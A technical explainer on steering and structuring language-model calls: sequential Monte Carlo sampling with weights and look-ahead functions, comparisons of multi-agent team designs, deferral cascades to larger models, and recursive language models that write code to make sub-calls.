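Masking discards the total probability $L$ that the model gave to the permitted tokens. At the second token of the example, $L$ is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Importance sampling keeps $L$ as a weight. Masked sampling produces "ax" with probability 0.9 and "bx" with probability 0.1, so multiplying by the weights gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "ax" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "bx". These are the model's original probabilities, and they give "bx" its correct share of 91%.

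In general, the sampler may draw from any distribution $q$ that can produce every string with a positive target probability. This is the proposal. Each string then gets the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{p(s)\,\Phi(s)}{q(s)}$$

and the sampler picks its output at random in proportion to the weights. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, state two guarantees: the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, and the weighted sample converges to $g$ as it grows.

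Small samples can be far off, though. Suppose ten masked draws give nine copies of "ax" and one of "bx". The usual measure of how much such a sample is worth is the effective sample size:

$$\hat N=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is 0.99² / 0.8109, or about 1.2. The ten draws give little more information than one would, because a single string has nearly all the weight.

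The sampler can also fail without any sign of trouble. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, none of the ten draws starts with "b". All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is ten, its best possible value, although the sampler has missed 91% of the target's probability. On average, ten draws return "bx" about 61% of the time, and reaching 90% takes roughly 100 draws. Loula and colleagues note that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between target and proposal, measured in nats.

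### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling finishes every string before it looks at the weights. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) looks at them along the way. It keeps several partial strings, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1, and repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

1. **Extend.** Add a token to each particle, using the mask if there is one.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the particle's weight by a correction for the new token.
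3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles from the old set, in proportion to the weights, and give them all the same weight. Heavy particles tend to get several copies and light ones tend to disappear.

Loula and colleagues split the potentials in two. The cheap ones, such as a grammar, go into the mask. The expensive ones, such as running the code written so far, apply only to the token that the sampler actually chose. If $\Phi_{\text{exp}}$ is the product of the expensive potentials, the update for particle $i$ at step $t$ is

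$$w_t^{(i)}=w_{t-1}^{(i)}\;\cdot\;L\!\left(s_{<t}^{(i)}\right)\;\cdot\;\frac{\Phi_{\text{exp}}\!\left(s_{\le t}^{(i)}\right)}{\Phi_{\text{exp}}\!\left(s_{<t}^{(i)}\right)}$$

The factor $L$ corrects the bias that the mask introduces, and the fraction measures whether the latest token made the text look better or worse. The program resamples only if the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles.

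If the text continues for 500 tokens after the "x", importance sampling completes all ten particles, even though the nine that begin "ax" each carry very little weight compared with the one that begins "bx". SMC resamples after the second token. The "bx" particle holds 91% of the weight, so on average its copies fill about nine of the ten places, and nearly all the remaining computation goes into continuing them.

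In a cascade, a step can be a whole thought instead of a token. In the earlier ten-step program, each step passes its check with probability 0.8. Rejection sampling that stops at the first failed check needs about 42 thoughts for every run that passes all ten. SMC with ten particles replaces the two or so that fail at each step with copies of those that passed. It generates 100 thoughts and will almost certainly end with ten runs that passed every check. That is ten thoughts per finished run, but the runs are not independent, because many of them share their early steps.

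### The ideal look-ahead

In the two-token example, resampling cannot rescue a sample that contains no "b", since nothing distinguishes "a" from "b" until the second token. The sampler would need to know in advance how likely each beginning is to end well. The function that gives this is the ideal twist:

$$\psi^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\mid s' \text{ begins with } s\right]$$

The function $\psi^*$ gives the average final score over all the ways the model might continue. Here $\psi^*(a)$ is 0.01 and $\psi^*(b)$ is 0.9. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the first token by these values gives 0.009 and 0.09, so the sampler would pick "b" 91% of the time, and a single draw would follow the target exactly. Xefteri and colleagues call an approximation to this function a shaping function, and papers on reinforcement learning call it a value function.

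Computing the ideal twist exactly is as hard as computing $Z$, because $Z$ is the ideal twist of the empty string. A builder therefore has to approximate it by writing a rule by hand, sampling a few continuations and averaging their scores, or training a network to predict it.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how accurate the approximation must be. Under the ideal twist, the score of any beginning equals the average score of its one-step continuations. In the example, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099. Zhu and Lu measure how far an approximate score departs from this rule at each step. If the departure is at most on the order of $1/T$ for a text of $T$ steps, the computation SMC requires grows only polynomially with $T$. With larger errors, the computation any sampler requires can be exponential in the worst case. Roughly,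 reasoning ten times as long needs a scorer ten times as accurate at each step.

A twist is most useful when success is rare, but it is also hardest to train then, because the network learns partly from examples of successful text. Kim and colleagues retrain the story model on the sampler's own output, which makes toxic stories less rare, and then train the twist again. The divergence between the target and the twisted proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round, but only to 7.02 in the second. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) trains a network to predict the ideal twist in a single pass, but for diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over many steps instead of writing it from left to right.

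### LLaMPPL

Lew and colleagues built these methods into LLaMPPL, a Python library from 2023 that runs Meta's LLaMA models. The programmer writes a `step` function, and the library runs it on many particles and handles the weights and the resampling. The two-token task looks roughly like this:

```python
class EndsInX(Model):
    def step(self):
        self.s += self.sample(self.transformer(self.s))
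        self.s += self.sample(self.transformer(self.s))
        self.condition(self.s.endswith("x"))
        self.finish()
```

`transformer` returns the model's distribution over the next token, and `sample` draws from it. `condition` is the true-or-false form of `observe`. With ten particles, this program ends with no valid string about 35% of the time. The programmer can avoid that by not drawing the last token at all:

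```python
class EndsInX(Model):
    def step(self):
        self.s += self.sample(self.transformer(self.s))
        self.observe(self.transformer(self.s), "x")
        self.s += "x"
        self.finish()
```

Here `observe` multiplies the weight by 0.01 after "a" and by 0.9 after "b". This is the masked sampler with corrected weights. Both programs define the same posterior, but the second always returns samples. This makes its failures harder to notice, because in 35% of cases all ten particles begin with "a".

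`sample` also accepts a proposal. The library draws from the proposal and corrects the weight automatically, so a programmer can try any method of guessing good tokens without changing the target. One demonstration task was to complete a sentence so that the completion was likely under two different prompts. With the same number of particles, a proposal that used both prompts gave better results than one that used a single prompt.

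The library stores the model's internal computations for text that several particles share, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search, a standard method that also tracks several partial strings. Beam search looks for the single most probable string, which can favor very short completions because the probability of longer ones is spread over many variants. With a wide beam, it completed "The Fed says" with just "no". The paper is a short workshop piece with demonstrations and no benchmark, so evidence that the approach improves answers came later.

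### Which part does the work

Loula and colleagues supplied that evidence in 2025 by comparing seven methods on four tasks. Methods that use particles had ten each. The tasks were writing a robot planner's goal in a formal language, proposing drug-like molecules, writing Python for data analysis, and turning questions into SQL database queries. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for the Python task. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard index of drug-likeness.

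| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and expensive check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
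| Full SMC, with all four | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The gaps are there because the model already wrote grammatical Python, so the data science task had no mask.

The source of the gains differed by task. For SQL, the largest part of the nine-point improvement came from the weights that correct for the mask, and resampling added no measurable gain. For data science, most of the gain came from running the unfinished program and checking for errors, and resampling added six points. For molecules, the improvement required both resampling and a validator for partial formulas. Resampling did not help without the validator, presumably because it had no useful signal to act on.

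For goals, resampling with only the grammar reached 0.401, so adding the computationally heavy check helped little. Few users could run that check anyway, since it simulates the correct plan and tests whether the outcome matches the proposed goal. The goal result is the most dramatic of the four, but the data science result is a better guide to what a builder can expect, because anyone can run half-written code on sample data.

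Resampling also saved computation. On three tasks, full SMC did at least as well as importance sampling while using a tenth as many particles. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues estimated how close each method came to the target distribution on one representative problem per task. Methods that came closer generally scored better, which supports the claim that better inference caused the improvement.

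### Guiding the sampler with a reward

In these experiments, the potentials were mostly rules. Much of the work in 2026 uses grades instead, often from a process reward model, which is a model trained to score unfinished reasoning. (Using such a grade only at the end, to choose the best of several finished answers, is a simpler technique.)

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs 16 particles and scores them after every block of text. Blocks are 64 tokens long for code and 512 for maths and science. After resampling, the program redraws the latest block of low-scoring duplicates. To decide whether to accept the new block, it samples two continuations of each version and compares their scores. These continuations estimate the ideal twist without training.

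Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, solved 32.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on its own. It solved 78.7% with reward-guided SMC and 87.8% with the look-ahead added. On MATH-500, the figures were 49.8%, 71.0% and 79.0%.

These gains need some discounting. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes the model favor its likelier tokens, already solves 52.4% of HumanEval. The reward there comes from running unit tests, and unit tests also decide the final score. If they are the same tests, the sampler is choosing its answers using the tests that will grade them. The best-of-N baseline, which picks one of several finished answers, chose by the model's own probability and had no access to the reward, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of SMC. The better version adds both the look-ahead and the redrawing of blocks, so the nine-point gain can't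 be credited to either one alone. The paper describes its method as consistently better than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO scores slightly higher on MATH-500, at 78.5% to 78.2%.

Another group of methods works without a scorer by sampling from the model's own distribution raised to a power, $p(s)^\alpha$, which makes likely texts even more likely. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) shows that one, Power-SMC, is standard SMC, and that another, Scalable Power Sampling, amounts to SMC with an estimated twist. In experiments by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, these methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 to about 71%, matching reward-guided SMC without look-ahead. For maths, much of the benefit may therefore come from sharpening the model's distribution rather than from the scorer's grades.

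Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that SMC comes close to its target if the scorer is accurate on average and no single step changes the chance of success too much. The number of particles their bound requires grows with the square of the number of steps. They also prove that any method without look-ahead needs more particles as texts get longer, even if its scores are always within a constant factor of the true values. In controlled tests, the theory predicted the sampling error well.

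They then compared SMC with the best of 32 finished answers on MATH-500, running each method 100 times per problem, and SMC did better on most problems. But the scorer's accuracy did not explain the results, and a scorer further from the ideal was often associated with more correct answers. So SMC seems to help with maths for reasons the theory doesn't explain, and a builder can't assume that a more faithful sampler will give better answers.

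### Where these methods run into trouble

Masking and token-by-token weights require token probabilities, which some providers hide. Lew and colleagues wrote in 2023 that commercial interfaces kept no memory between requests, so building a text one token at a time would take a huge number of calls, each resending everything written so far.

A cascade can avoid part of this problem by extending the text one whole thought at a time. If the model itself is the proposal, its probabilities cancel out of the weight, leaving the score of the new partial text divided by the score of the old one. The program then needs only a scorer and ordinary model calls that continue a given text. This is probably the most practical form of SMC for a builder who pays for access to a closed model.

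**Loss of diversity.** Every resampling step makes copies, and after enough steps all the particles may descend from one early guess. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that samplers guided by a process reward model tend to commit too early, because the reward model is overconfident about partial solutions. This is a serious problem because variety is much of the reason for sampling in parallel. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that parallel attempts do better than sequential ones mainly because they explore more solutions.

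It helps to resample only when the effective sample size is low, and to redraw duplicates. LLaMPPL extends each particle in several ways and then selects without replacement to avoid keeping duplicates. None of these methods recovers an approach that the sampler has already dropped. The final particles are also not independent, so agreement among them doesn't count as a vote.

**Scores for unfinished text.** Many conditions can't be checked on a partial text. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, steer small models to practise a particular construction with a learner, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". A potential that gave zero to every sentence that had not yet reached "enjoy" would eliminate every particle at the first word. So they write one function that takes little compute and rewards signs in the partial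 sentence that the construction may appear, and a stricter one that parses the finished sentence. Loula and colleagues handle Python in a similar way, by cutting the partial program back to its last complete statement before running it.

SMC can work very well if a task has a natural score for each word. Xefteri and colleagues asked for sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure and used a tagger that labels each word as the model writes it. With SMC, the score of GPT2-large, a model from 2019, for matching the structure rose from 12 to 94 out of 100. A long argument has no such word-by-word check. It may also contain a mistake that the model would have corrected later, and a scorer that penalizes the mistake then removes a run that would have succeeded.

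Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Loula and colleagues used models of at most 70 billion parameters in their own sampler, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion. Reasoning models already try alternatives and check their work within a single call, so the same methods may well add less to them, but these experiments do not settle that.

The October 2026 study by McCurdy and colleagues gives the best indication of where steering still helps. Eight particles raised a half-billion-parameter model from 58% to 98% on five constructions, above the 96% that an earlier study had reported for a model 140 times larger. But plain rejection sampling is a strong alternative here. If every prompt had the same 58% chance of success, all eight independent attempts would fail only about once in a thousand. Prompts differ in difficulty, however, and McCurdy and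 colleagues report similar trends when they compare SMC with rejection sampling.

They then extended the method to more than 1,200 constructions using DisCIPL, in which a larger model writes the sampling program. GPT-5.4 wrote the programs, which steered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On upper-intermediate grammar, the steered model succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.4 when prompted directly. Direct prompting was therefore the better choice for anyone who can call a frontier model for each answer. Steering makes sense for a small model that has to run cheaply or on the learner's own phone.

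## Deciding how many calls to make and which model answers them

Before choosing a sampling method, a builder has to decide how many calls the program will make and which model will answer each one. The simplest choice is one call, or one agent that makes many calls but keeps a single running history. The alternatives are a fixed sequence of calls, parallel calls whose outputs the program merges, and a coordinator that assigns work to other agents. These designs differ mainly in how much information each call receives.

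### What gets lost between calls

A single agent doesn't have to pass information between contexts. But it has to go through its sources one at a time, and it may make poor use of a very long history.

A fixed sequence gives each call a narrower task. This can be useful in itself, as in Selection-Inference, which withholds the question from the call that draws the conclusion. But a later call receives only the text an earlier one produced. Parallel calls finish sooner and cover more material, but no call can use another's findings, and the step that merges the outputs has to handle contradictions.

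A coordinator can divide up the work and compare the results, but it has to compress what it knows into instructions, and the workers have to compress what they find into reports. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes a customer-service system where this went badly. The coordinator planned the work and talked to the customer, but only a second agent saw the definitions of the database tools. Of the coordinator's 2,744 instructions to change the database, 13% named a tool that did not exist and 19% used argument names that the tool did not accept. The second agent corrected these, and refused or diverted another 41%. Only a quarter of the instructions went through as written. In a very small trial where the coordinator could see the tool definitions, 13 out of 18 did.

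### A comparison of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all using the same prompts and tools. In the independent team, three agents work alone and the program joins their outputs without a vote. In the centralized team, a coordinator directs three workers for up to five rounds. In the decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

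The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more. It used five architectures for each pairing of model and benchmark, which makes 260 configurations. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +80.8% |
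| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

The largest loss was also in Minecraft, where the independent team solved 17.0% of tasks, a relative drop of 70.0%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

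The two extremes are easy to understand from the logs. A question about a company splits into regulatory news, financial filings and effects on operations, which three workers can research at the same time. The single agent searched one source after another and never got far into any of them. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

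Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but they matched only reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet successes per thousand tokens fell from 67.7 to 21.5, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens presumably went on messages and repeated prompts. This makes the teams' losses more striking and their gains a little less so.

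### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to the success rates. Let $P$ be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

This is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the regression predicts that adding agents will make performance worse, presumably because there is less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same.

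The exact number is not very reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were known exactly, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient also stops being statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarity between results from the same benchmark. The paper calls saturation its most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after this correction is the single agent's own score, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

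On software repair and command-line tasks, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. Each combination had only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

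The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with only the first four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513. Yet the regression picks the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations. Picking at random would give 20%, and a model that used only the language model's general capability got 54%.

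The two figures are compatible because choosing an architecture only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the model predicts a score of 60% for a team and 50% for a single agent, and the true scores are 30% and 20%. Both predictions are off by 30 points, but the team is still the right choice.

The held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the others, so the 87% does not measure how well the predictive model would do on a new kind of task. Google's own summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), overstates this when it reports that the model identifies the best architecture for 87% of "unseen tasks". The predictive model did badly even on a familiar benchmark when the language models were new. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the hybrid team was not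 the best with any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 39% and the single agent scored 45%.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, relative to a single agent set at 1. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the execution logs, and don't measure how often answers are wrong.

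Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the average success rates, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams the ratio was 1.01. A user would therefore see 18% more failures from the independent team, far short of 17 times as many.

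The larger figure is also odd. If it measures work caused by coordination failures, it should be low for independent agents, since they never coordinate, and the paper's own classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. In the regression, amplification did not significantly predict success by itself. Because the program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them, the result does not show how well parallel calls followed by a majority vote would work.

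The error counts are better evidence for a central check. Independent agents lost track of something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. So a coordinator can restore some of the context lost when the work is split, if it reads and compares the reports.

### Testing the rule on customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. They used six small and mid-sized models, none of them frontier models. Their team of agents had a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation.

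Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the basic checks. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve and tied in one. In two of them, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the teams lost by 13 and 22 points. With the token limit removed, one of these teams matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points.

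About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The team was also supposed to prevent wrongful changes to the database. It made 43 of them, compared with 55 for the single agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The coordinator didn't know the tools, which was a serious handicap, and Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment after fixing this. The team gained 10 points in one combination near the threshold when a different model played the customer. So the study is stronger evidence against this design than against teams in general, but it does show that a score below 45% isn't enough reason to build a team.

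Results for coding are also mixed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work", but Zhang's experiments with parallel subagents found small gains. This may be because an agent that delegates still controls the whole task, while two agents working as equals have to keep each other informed.

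### Comparing at equal cost

Many reports of successful teams compare them with a single call, which is unfair because a team makes many calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. The studies contained 123 cases where a team beat a single call and where there was also a baseline of repeated samples from one model. In 53 of these, the team's gain disappeared against that baseline, though most of the 53 gains over a single call had been small enough to be noise. The selection leans towards sceptical studies, so the result doesn't show how often teams fail in general.

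The cost of a debate is higher than the number of calls suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the others' latest messages. If $r$ is the share of a normal call's tokens that the model writes itself, the debate costs as much as

$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

independent answers. Five agents and three rounds make 15 calls. With $r = 0.2$, the reading adds the equivalent of 8 more, for a total of 23.

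In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate of this size used about as many tokens as 22 independent answers. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debating each other scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. That difference is within the margin of error, but the debates more often ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer (16.4% of questions, against 2.4% for five independent answers).

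*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team, using the same number of thinking tokens for each. The tests cover three model families and use questions that require several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless its use of context had deteriorated past a certain point. This exception matters to anyone whose documents barely fit into one prompt.

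### When communication can help

If every agent has the same prompt, discussion cannot add information about the answer. It can still help by giving the models more computation, but so can more samples or longer reasoning. Discussion has a further advantage if the agents hold different information, have an outside check such as a test suite, or use models that make different mistakes.

A simple model from *PACE* shows how debate can help weak agents and harm strong ones. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of agents is right at the start, the round changes that share by

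$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

Accuracy falls when $p$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55%, and agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The limit depends on how readily the models change each other's answers, so there is no reason to expect 45% everywhere. A perfect outside check would stop right answers from becoming wrong, making $b$ zero and removing the limit.

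Giving agents different information helps only if they share it. In another of the experiments, each of five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one, so together they had all the information they needed. The agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time after debating, which was better than the 7.7% from a vote but worse than guessing among the four candidates. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. Replacing the agents' messages with messages about other questions raised accuracy to 24.8%, although that version used more tokens.

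A single call given all the facts scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The model tested was small and older, and stronger ones may share information better. Still, if the material fits into one prompt, splitting it up adds the problem of sharing information between calls.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) concludes from theory that once a hierarchy of agents is close to its limit, adding more agents achieves little, and improvement has to come from better messages or less correlated errors.

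There is also no good general number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports an optimum of about eight for web development, but that is the number that minimises tokens per agent. The builder pays for total tokens, which kept rising with every agent added.

### Deferring hard cases to a larger model

Teams usually spend more in the hope of better answers, whereas a deferral cascade tries to spend less without losing many. Its rule is usually a threshold: the program scores the small model's answer and calls the large model if the score is too low. If the small model costs $c_1$ per case, the large one costs $c_2$, and the program defers a share $D$ of the cases, the average cost is

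$$c_1+D\,c_2$$

Suppose a program sends every case to a small model, which costs 1 unit per call, and defers a quarter of the cases to a large model, which costs 20. The average cost per case is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 units. If the small model gets 92% of the cases that aren't deferred right, and the large model gets 80% of the deferred cases right, overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.89.

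Whether this is a good deal depends on what the models would do alone. Suppose the small model would get only 50% of the deferred cases right, and the large one would get 94% of the kept cases right:

| Method | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 1 | 81.5% |
| Small model first, then defer a random quarter | 6 | 83.8% |
| Small model first, then defer the hard quarter | 6 | 89.0% |
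| Large model only | 20 | 90.5% |

The cascade scores 1.5 points lower than the large model and costs 70% less. Most of its gain over the small model comes from deferring the right cases, since random deferral costs as much and improves results little. The cascade stays cheaper than the large model until it defers 95% of cases, so at prices like these the builder should worry mostly about the score. Deferred cases also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

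For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the standard score is the probability that the small model gives to its chosen label. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues studied the case where the output is text. The obvious equivalent is the probability of the whole answer, or its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Every token has a probability below one, so each additional token lowers the sum. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a fifty-token answer 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the short answer and defer the long one, although every token in both had the same probability.

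Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this penalty but tends to overcorrect, so the program defers short answers too often. Averaging also hides individual low-probability tokens. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the last, a person's name, has 0.2, the average log-probability is about the same as if every token had 0.91. But the name may be the only part the user cares about, and it is probably wrong.

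Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at the distribution of token probabilities. The lowest probability would catch the doubtful name. For other tasks, a different quantile (the value below which a given share of the tokens falls) worked better, and none was best for every task. So they trained a small deferral rule that takes several quantiles as input. It was the most consistent method across their tests, and adding internal signals from both models improved it further. They used FLAN-T5 models, which have at most 11 billion parameters and don't write long reasoning, so their results are mainly useful for explaining what can go wrong.

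With a reasoning model, the token probabilities of the final answer are an even weaker signal, because they depend on the single chain of thought the model sampled, and some providers hide them. A builder can instead train a scorer on the text of the question and answer, as the 2023 system FrugalGPT did. A builder can also sample the small model several times and defer when its answers differ, but this costs more, and Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning models often give the same wrong answer each time.

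A router decides which model to call before either has answered. In the example, a router that sent the same quarter of cases straight to the large model would cost 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75, hardly less than the cascade's 6. It would also have to identify the hard cases from the question alone. Routing makes more sense when the prices are closer. If the small model cost 10, the cascade would cost 15 and the router 12.5.

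### Mixing models within a team

It may seem natural to use the strongest model as the coordinator and cheaper ones as workers. The limited evidence from Kim and colleagues points the other way. On web research, a weaker Claude model coordinating stronger workers scored 42%, and the reverse arrangement 37%. The figures were 23% and 18% for Gemini, and 21% and 19% for GPT-5. But all the centralized teams that mixed models did worse than teams made up of the stronger model alone, by 12.6 points on average. (A chart in the same paper has the Claude mixture beating the all-strong team, so the numbers for that pair are doubtful.)

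Whether the builder or the models should set the structure may also depend on how strong the models are. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) finds that strong models do better when they organise themselves, while weaker ones benefit from a rigid structure. A builder who uses small models to save money should therefore expect to write more of the program by hand.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Start with one agent that sees all the relevant material, and measure how often it succeeds on real tasks. With 20 tasks the result may be off by about 20 percentage points, and with 100 by about 10.
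2. If it succeeds more than about half the time, assume that a team will not help unless a test shows otherwise.
3. If its answers vary from run to run, try repeated samples with a vote or a check before trying a debate.
4. Use parallel workers if the parts of the task don't depend on each other's results, or if the material is too long for one agent to use well. Give the coordinator the tool definitions, and have it compare the workers' reports before merging them.
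5. Compare the team with a single agent that may spend as many tokens in total. Keep the team only if it wins, or if it finishes sooner and the time saved is worth the extra cost.
6. If accuracy is already good enough and cost is the problem, put a smaller model in front and defer the hard cases. Set the threshold using cases with known answers, and check the accuracy of the kept cases separately, because the large model never sees those.

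## Letting a model write the program that calls other models

In the designs so far, a person fixed the order of the calls or wrote a loop in which a model chose one action at a time. A model can also write the whole program once it has the task, as Claude Code does with its workflow scripts. *Dynamic workflows* (Vonk, 2026) contrasts these scripts with ordinary subagents, where the main model decides turn by turn what to do next and every result goes into its context window.

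Keeping the results out of that window matters most for large jobs. If 500 agents each return a report of 1,000 tokens, a main model that receives them all must read half a million tokens. A script can sort, count or merge the reports first and give the main model a single page.

A person could write such a script too, but would have to write it before seeing the input. Anthropic's stated reason for generating scripts is that one that has to work for every case tends to be generic, while a model can write one for the case at hand.

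### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, turned this idea into a short general algorithm. From outside, a recursive language model looks like an ordinary call. Inside, it works as follows:

1. The system opens a Python session that keeps its variables between commands. It stores the whole prompt in one variable and adds a function that calls a language model.
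2. It calls the main model, known as the root, with only a short description of the prompt: its length, its first few words and how to get at the rest.
3. The root writes code. The code can print parts of the prompt, search it, cut it up, and start sub-calls on the pieces.
4. The session runs the code. The system adds the code to the root's history, together with the length and the beginning of whatever the code printed.
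5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable named `Final`, and the system returns its value.

Suppose the prompt contains 3,000 letters from customers and asks how many complain about late delivery. A search for the word "late" would miss "my parcel took three weeks". After printing a sample to see how the letters are separated, the root might write this:

```python
letters = prompt.split("\n---\n")
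late = 0
for letter in letters:
    verdict = call("Does this letter complain about late "
                   "delivery? Answer yes or no. " + letter)
    if verdict.strip().lower() == "yes":
        late = late + 1
Final = str(late)
```

The loop starts 3,000 sub-calls, each with one short letter to judge. The root reads no letters outside the sample, and its history grows by the same few lines of code whether there are 3,000 letters or 30,000.

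Truncating the printed output in step 4 forces the root to use variables and sub-calls. It also slows the growth of the history. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token window can hold 136 turns, and each turn can start any number of sub-calls.

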